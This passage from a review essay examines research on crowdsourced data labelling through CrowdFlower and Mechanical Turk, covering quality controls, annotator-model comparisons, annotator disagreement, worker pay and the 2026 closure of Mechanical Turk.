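Finin and colleagues ran one of the earliest trials outside CrowdFlower, but it was too small and had too many problems to show much. Workers marked each of the 506 words in 30 tweets as part of the name of a person, organisation or place, or as none of these. The job cost $2.19. The researchers wrote thirteen test questions, the minimum CrowdFlower allowed.

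While the job was running, workers were answering only 61% of the test questions correctly. Finin and colleagues thought faults in CrowdFlower's tools might be responsible. The system had failed to store some of their test questions and could not handle any longer than ten words. They do not report how accurate the final labels were, so the trial can't confirm the company's claim, which they quote, that test questions cut error rates in half. They found the tools useful and the support staff quick to help, but they were not fully independent, because Dolores Labs gave them a grant to use the system.

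In *Getting Expert Quality from the Crowd for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Bentivogli, Federico and colleagues (2011) repeated an expert ranking of machine translations from Arabic into English, using untrained workers hired through CrowdFlower. They concluded that CrowdFlower's test questions were enough on their own to bring the data close to expert quality.

Li, Bravo and colleagues (2016), in *A crowdsourcing workflow for extracting chemical-induced disease relations from free text*, asked workers whether research abstracts described a chemical as causing a disease. Workers took a six-question quiz and had to keep their accuracy on hidden test questions at or above 70%. Five workers judged each possible link between a chemical and a disease, and the researchers accepted it if at least four said yes.

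Only 47.5% of the links they accepted this way were in the experts' gold labels, and they found 54% of the links the experts had listed. Excluding errors made by the software that picked out the names of chemicals and diseases raised these figures to 56.5% and 75.2%. Li and colleagues then examined 60 of the remaining errors and attributed 32 to the workers' judgment, 14 to the design of the task and 14 to the gold labels. In one case, five workers who had all passed the tests read that diazinon, "a common organophosphate insecticide", had been linked to lung cancer, and all five wrongly answered that organophosphate causes lung cancer.

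None of these studies separates the effect of training workers from the effect of removing bad ones. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, by Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues at Amazon, came closer. In its experiment, Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around up to fourteen faces in a picture. The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, and gave a missed face zero.

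Without test questions, the average score was 73.7 out of 100. It rose to 75.5 when workers got one test question, followed by detailed feedback, for every four ordinary tasks. Hettiachchi and colleagues warned workers that poor results would exclude them from future tasks, but did not block anyone or discard answers for failing. The improvement therefore came from the feedback, the warning, or weaker workers choosing to leave. A later version added bonuses, a running display of the worker's accuracy, and removal for repeated failure, and the average reached 79.3. Both scores were statistically significantly higher than the score without test questions.

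Putting all the test questions at the start also gave an average of 75.5, but quality declined as workers completed more tasks. Quality held steady when the questions continued throughout the job.

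## What later research confirmed and disputed

### How the practice spread

In June 2010, Chris Callison-Burch and Mark Dredze of Johns Hopkins University ran a workshop in Los Angeles on creating speech and language data with Mechanical Turk. Amazon supplied 35 credits of $100 each, CrowdFlower let participants use its software for free, and teams had ten days to collect whatever data they liked. The organisers accepted 24 of the resulting papers and ten others. The 24 teams spent roughly $2,400 in total to gather data including handwritten shopping lists in Arabic, ratings of accented English, and word lists for dozens of languages.

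Callison-Burch and Dredze conclude in their overview, *Creating Speech and Language Data With Amazon's Mechanical Turk* (2010), that data from Mechanical Turk is cheap but not trivial to get. Participants had struggled to attract workers, set prices, write instructions and catch cheats. The organisers advised researchers to mix in items with known answers, report how well workers agreed with experts on a small sample, and publish the data. The organisers disagreed on whether cheap labels would make it pointless to develop programs that learn without labels.

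Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, tried to measure how common the practice had become. In November 2010 they searched the main online archive of language-processing papers for "Mechanical Turk" and checked each of the 124 results. They found that 86 had used the marketplace and the rest only discussed it. Up to 35 of the 86 came from the Los Angeles workshop. Fort and colleagues count one more workshop paper than the organisers do.

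None of this proves that the 2008 paper caused the growth. Some researchers had used Mechanical Turk before the paper appeared, and Amazon paid for many of the workshop's experiments. Citations are even weaker evidence, because some papers cite it to disagree with it. Better evidence of its influence is that Callison-Burch and Dredze repeat its advice to weight workers by their accuracy against gold labels, and that researchers who build statistical models of annotators adopted its data as a standard test.

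### Harder tasks

The 2008 word-sense test used one noun with three senses. In *Anveshan*, Bhardwaj, Passonneau and colleagues (2010) tested words with more senses, which they took from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings. Five or six trained annotators labeled 100 uses of each of ten words. Fourteen or fifteen Mechanical Turk workers then labeled uses of three of these words, all adjectives.

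They compared the groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators and corrects for chance. Alpha is (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), where *A* is the share of cases in which two people agree and *C* is the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Word | Senses offered | Alpha, trained annotators | Alpha, workers |
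|---|---|---|---|
| long | 9 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| fair | 10 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| quiet | 6 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that a few trained annotators were better than a larger number of untrained ones. Fort and colleagues cite this as contradicting the 2008 result, and note that the words averaged 9.5 senses. That average covers all ten words, but the three that workers labelled average 8.3.

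The contradiction is less direct than it looks, because alpha measures how well individuals agree, while the 2008 claim was about pooled answers. Suppose a word has nine equally common senses, and each worker picks the right one 45% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other eight. Alpha would be about 0.15, the same as for "long", yet the most popular answer among fourteen such workers would be right well over 90% of the time. Real mistakes cluster on similar senses, so the true figure would be lower. But Bhardwaj and colleagues had no gold labels and did not score the workers' vote, so their experiment doesn't show how accurate that vote was.

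The number of senses a word has may not be the main difficulty. In *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators*, related work on the ten words, Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues found that agreement among trained annotators did not depend on it. In a message to a linguists' mailing list, *WSD / # WordNet senses / Mechanical Turk*, Erk (2013) passed on the suggestion that workers may need the task phrased differently than experts do.

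Passonneau later returned to the problem with Carpenter and reached a more favourable conclusion. They collected up to 25 labels on each of about 1,000 sentences for 45 words, including "long" and "fair". They admitted only workers who had completed 20,000 tasks and had a 98% approval rate, and combined the answers with Dawid and Skene's method. For 42 of the words, the method gave about 80% or more of the final labels a probability above 0.99. On the four words they examined closely, they found no evidence that a trained annotator's label carried more information than a worker's.

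The workers' pooled labels cost $0.33 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the earlier labels by trained students, most of which came from one person. Passonneau and Carpenter judge the pooled labels to be at least as good. This is good evidence that selected workers can handle fine distinctions, but again there was no outside gold standard. The probabilities may also be too high, because the method treats up to 25 answers per sentence as independent evidence.

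*Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (Gillick and Liu, 2010) tested crowd workers on a different kind of hard task, judging summaries. Eight programs had each summarised news stories on 44 topics, and experts had already scored the summaries from 1 to 10. Gillick and Liu paid workers seven cents per summary to score them on the same scale, with two workers on each, for a total of $55. They rejected nearly 30% of the work because workers had finished in under 25 seconds.

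The workers' ranking for overall quality differed from the experts'. The workers' top choice was a crude baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article, while the experts ranked it sixth. Both groups rated it the best written, and Gillick and Liu suggest that the workers had trouble separating good writing from good content.

Most of the disagreement between workers and experts comes from that one program. Without it, the workers' ranking matches the experts' except that the fourth and fifth places swap, and the correlation between the two sets of average scores rises from 0.66 to 0.98. So the workers were fairly good at ranking ordinary summarisers but bad at spotting fluent text that missed the point, which is a serious weakness for comparing programs that write fluently. Individual workers' scores were also very noisy. Two workers scoring the same summary differed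 by 2.4 points on average, and differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variation in workers' scores, compared with 28% in the experts'.

The test was harsher than the 2008 one because it used two workers per item instead of ten, and the workers saw two model summaries but not the original articles. Gillick and Liu doubted that adding workers would fix the ranking unless the task was also redesigned. That seems right if most workers preferred fluent text.

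### What statistical models add to a vote

Several groups reanalysed the 2008 answers to see whether they could get better labels from the same workers. One popular method is MACE, which Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (2013). It assumes that each worker gives the true answer with a fixed probability, called the worker's credibility. The rest of the time, the worker ignores the item and answers from habit, for example by nearly always clicking the first option. MACE estimates each worker's credibility and habits from the answers alone, without gold labels.

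Bob Carpenter had proposed a different refinement in 2008, a hierarchical version of Dawid and Skene's method. Most workers on the entailment task had labelled only twenty pairs, too few to estimate their error rates well. His method therefore pulls each worker's estimated rates towards the group average, more strongly for workers who have labelled fewer items.

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, by Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, compares these methods on three of the 2008 tasks and on data from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players decide what expressions in a text refer to. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the gold labels.

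| Task | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Hierarchical version | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (2008) | 90 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| Event order (2008) | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Word sense (2008) | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Phrase Detectives | 88 | 94 | 89 | 93 |

On the 2008 data, the models help noticeably only with entailment. They help more on the game data, where a few good players produced most of the annotations and many weak players produced the rest. The hierarchical version performs badly on the game data, probably because it treats all annotators as a single population and pulls its estimates for both groups towards one average.

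*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) gives a reason for the small gains. It found that complicated methods beat simple ones only when items had three or fewer labels or when many workers were unreliable. Majority vote did very well with five or more labels and mostly careful workers. The event-order and word-sense tasks fit this description. The entailment answers are a partial exception, because a model still helped with ten labels per pair.

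Models can also flag doubtful labels. Paun and colleagues found that accuracy rose on the entailment, event-order and game data when they set aside the items a model was least certain about. A researcher could send those items to an expert and keep the rest.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

All these methods are designed to find one true answer per item, but Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that there may not be one. Whether a wait is "a long time" may depend on the reader's age, and people from different communities may mean different things by "justice". If half the annotators always choose one sense and the other half another, neither half is necessarily careless. A majority vote records the reading of whichever group is larger in the sample and discards the other.

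Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore propose looking at the pattern of disagreement before treating the disagreement as error. One person who differs from everyone else may have misunderstood the task. On "long", one trained annotator kept choosing "none of the above", and removing her answers raised alpha from 0.67 to 0.80. If everyone mixes up the same two senses apparently at random, the definitions are probably too close. Stable groups of annotators who agree with each other suggest a real difference between readers. Their own evidence for such groups is thin. On the verb "show", two pairs of annotators had alphas of 0.52 and 0.53, only slightly above the 0.46 for all five.

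The usual reply is that many tasks do have a right answer. Two hotel records either describe the same hotel or they don't, so a worker who gets this wrong has made a mistake rather than offered another perspective. Passonneau and Carpenter defend pooling workers' answers even for word senses. They argue that a word's meaning depends on agreement among the people who use it, so many people's answers are better evidence than one expert's.

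They also found disagreements that neither the trained annotators nor the workers had caused. For the verb "meet", the annotators often chose the sense of meeting a want or need, while most workers chose satisfying a condition. A later edition of WordNet dropped the sense the workers had chosen. The best response in such a case is to fix the list of answers, but a researcher who saw only the winning label would not know the list needed fixing.

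Passonneau and Carpenter recommend publishing a probability with each label, so that a program is penalized less for failing to match an uncertain one. This helps with doubtful items but doesn't preserve differences of opinion. Suppose 15 of 25 workers choose one of two senses and 10 choose the other, and the method assumes each worker is right 75% of the time. Each vote multiplies the odds by 3, so the majority's five extra votes give odds of 3⁵, or 243 to 1. The published probability would be above 99%, even though 40% of the workers chose the other sense. To keep that information, researchers have to publish the individual answers, as Snow and colleagues did.

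Payment rules can also suppress honest disagreement before anyone counts the votes. Gillick and Liu warned workers that they would reject scores that strayed from the average of other people's scores, which gave workers who saw a summary differently a financial reason to hide it. Judging summaries is partly a matter of taste, and later experiments found that the ranking of summarisation programs can change with the raters' gender, age and race.

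### The dispute over pay

Fort and colleagues objected more to workers' pay than to the quality of their labels. They reported that workers on Mechanical Turk earned less than $2 an hour on average, could not bargain collectively, and had no guarantee of payment for good work. A requester could reject a worker's answers and still keep them.

Hourly pay in the 2008 experiment can't be calculated. Callison-Burch and Dredze write that workers put in over 140 hours of effort, which would mean about 18 cents an hour, but this figure appears to be the total time between posting the five tasks and receiving the last answers. Many people worked at once during those hours, and at times perhaps nobody did. Still, the word similarity task paid two cents for thirty judgments, so a worker had to finish all thirty in 36 seconds to earn even $2 an hour.

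One defence of low pay was that the work was a pastime. Callison-Burch and Dredze cite Panagiotis Ipeirotis's survey of 1,000 workers, in which most spent under eight hours a week on the site and earned less than $10. As a reason for doing the work, 70% of the Americans and 60% of the Indians said it was a fruitful way to spend free time and get some cash. Only 15% of the Americans and 27% of the Indians gave primary income as a reason.

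Fort and colleagues used the same survey but reached a different conclusion because they looked at who did most of the tasks relative to their numbers. The 20% of workers who used the site as a primary source of income completed more than a third of the tasks. A typical worker might have been earning pocket money, but a disproportionate share of a requester's labels came from people who needed the wages. Counting tasks rather than workers seems more relevant to the question of whom a research project is paying.

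Fort and colleagues also estimated that the site had between about 15,000 and 43,000 active workers, although more than 500,000 had registered. The surveyed workers reported doing between 138,654 and 395,106 tasks a week in total, and Fort and colleagues scaled this up to the whole site's output, which they put at 5.95 million. That figure is a conjecture, because they multiplied the recorded number of tasks by 8.5 to allow for quick tasks and repeated answers.

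Another defence was that higher pay did not buy better work. Gillick and Liu rejected more answers when they paid ten cents than when they paid seven, and Callison-Burch and Dredze had the impression that well-paid tasks attracted cheats. Fort and colleagues accept that requesters saw this pattern but blame the marketplace, where requesters couldn't tell good workers from bad in advance and offered everyone a low price, so good workers left. Even if low pay does not harm the labels, it may still be unfair to the workers.

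Fort and colleagues also worried that if funders came to expect Mechanical Turk prices, projects that paid trained annotators properly might lose their funding. They recommended games, better annotation software, and services that guaranteed a minimum payment.

Workers made similar complaints fifteen years later. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Krystal Kauffman writes that she began doing the work full-time in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home. She later became an organiser with Turkopticon, a workers' group that dealt with mass rejections and wrongly suspended accounts. To people who say that workers chose the low pay, she replies that she "had no meaningful choice". She acknowledges that a few institutions adopted fair-pay guidelines, but says the work was typically underpaid.

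### Programs as annotators and the end of Mechanical Turk

Language models can now do many of the labelling jobs that researchers once gave to crowds, and crowd workers can use them to complete tasks. Both have precedents from the time of the 2010 workshop. Fort and colleagues cite an experiment by Wais and others in which a simple word-counting program sorted businesses into categories such as "Automotive" and "Health" more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers did.

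Callison-Burch and Dredze caught workers on a $1 task pasting Urdu sentences into an online translator, against the instructions. They replaced the text with pictures of it, so that people who couldn't type Urdu had nothing to paste. They also rejected answers identical to a machine translation that the workers never saw. These defences are weaker against current language models, which can extract text from pictures and word the same answer in many ways.

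Requesters pool answers mainly because different people's mistakes tend to cancel out, but this may not happen when workers use language models. If five workers paste the question into the same model and get the same answer, the vote is only as accurate as the model. The requester pays for the same answer five times, and the agreement makes it look more reliable than it is. Test questions would not reveal the problem if the model answers them correctly.

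Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026. According to Kauffman, some users saw a banner about the closure in late August, and many workers heard about it from one another before Amazon e-mailed them in bulk. In the banner, Amazon said only that the decision followed "an assessment". TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) observed that it had become harder to distinguish what people can do from what computers can do, but Amazon did not give this as its reason.

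Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) do not give a reason for the closure either. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, after which Amazon approved the rest automatically. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from two other Amazon services for labelling data and reviewing programs' output. Past transactions will remain available until 28 January 2027.
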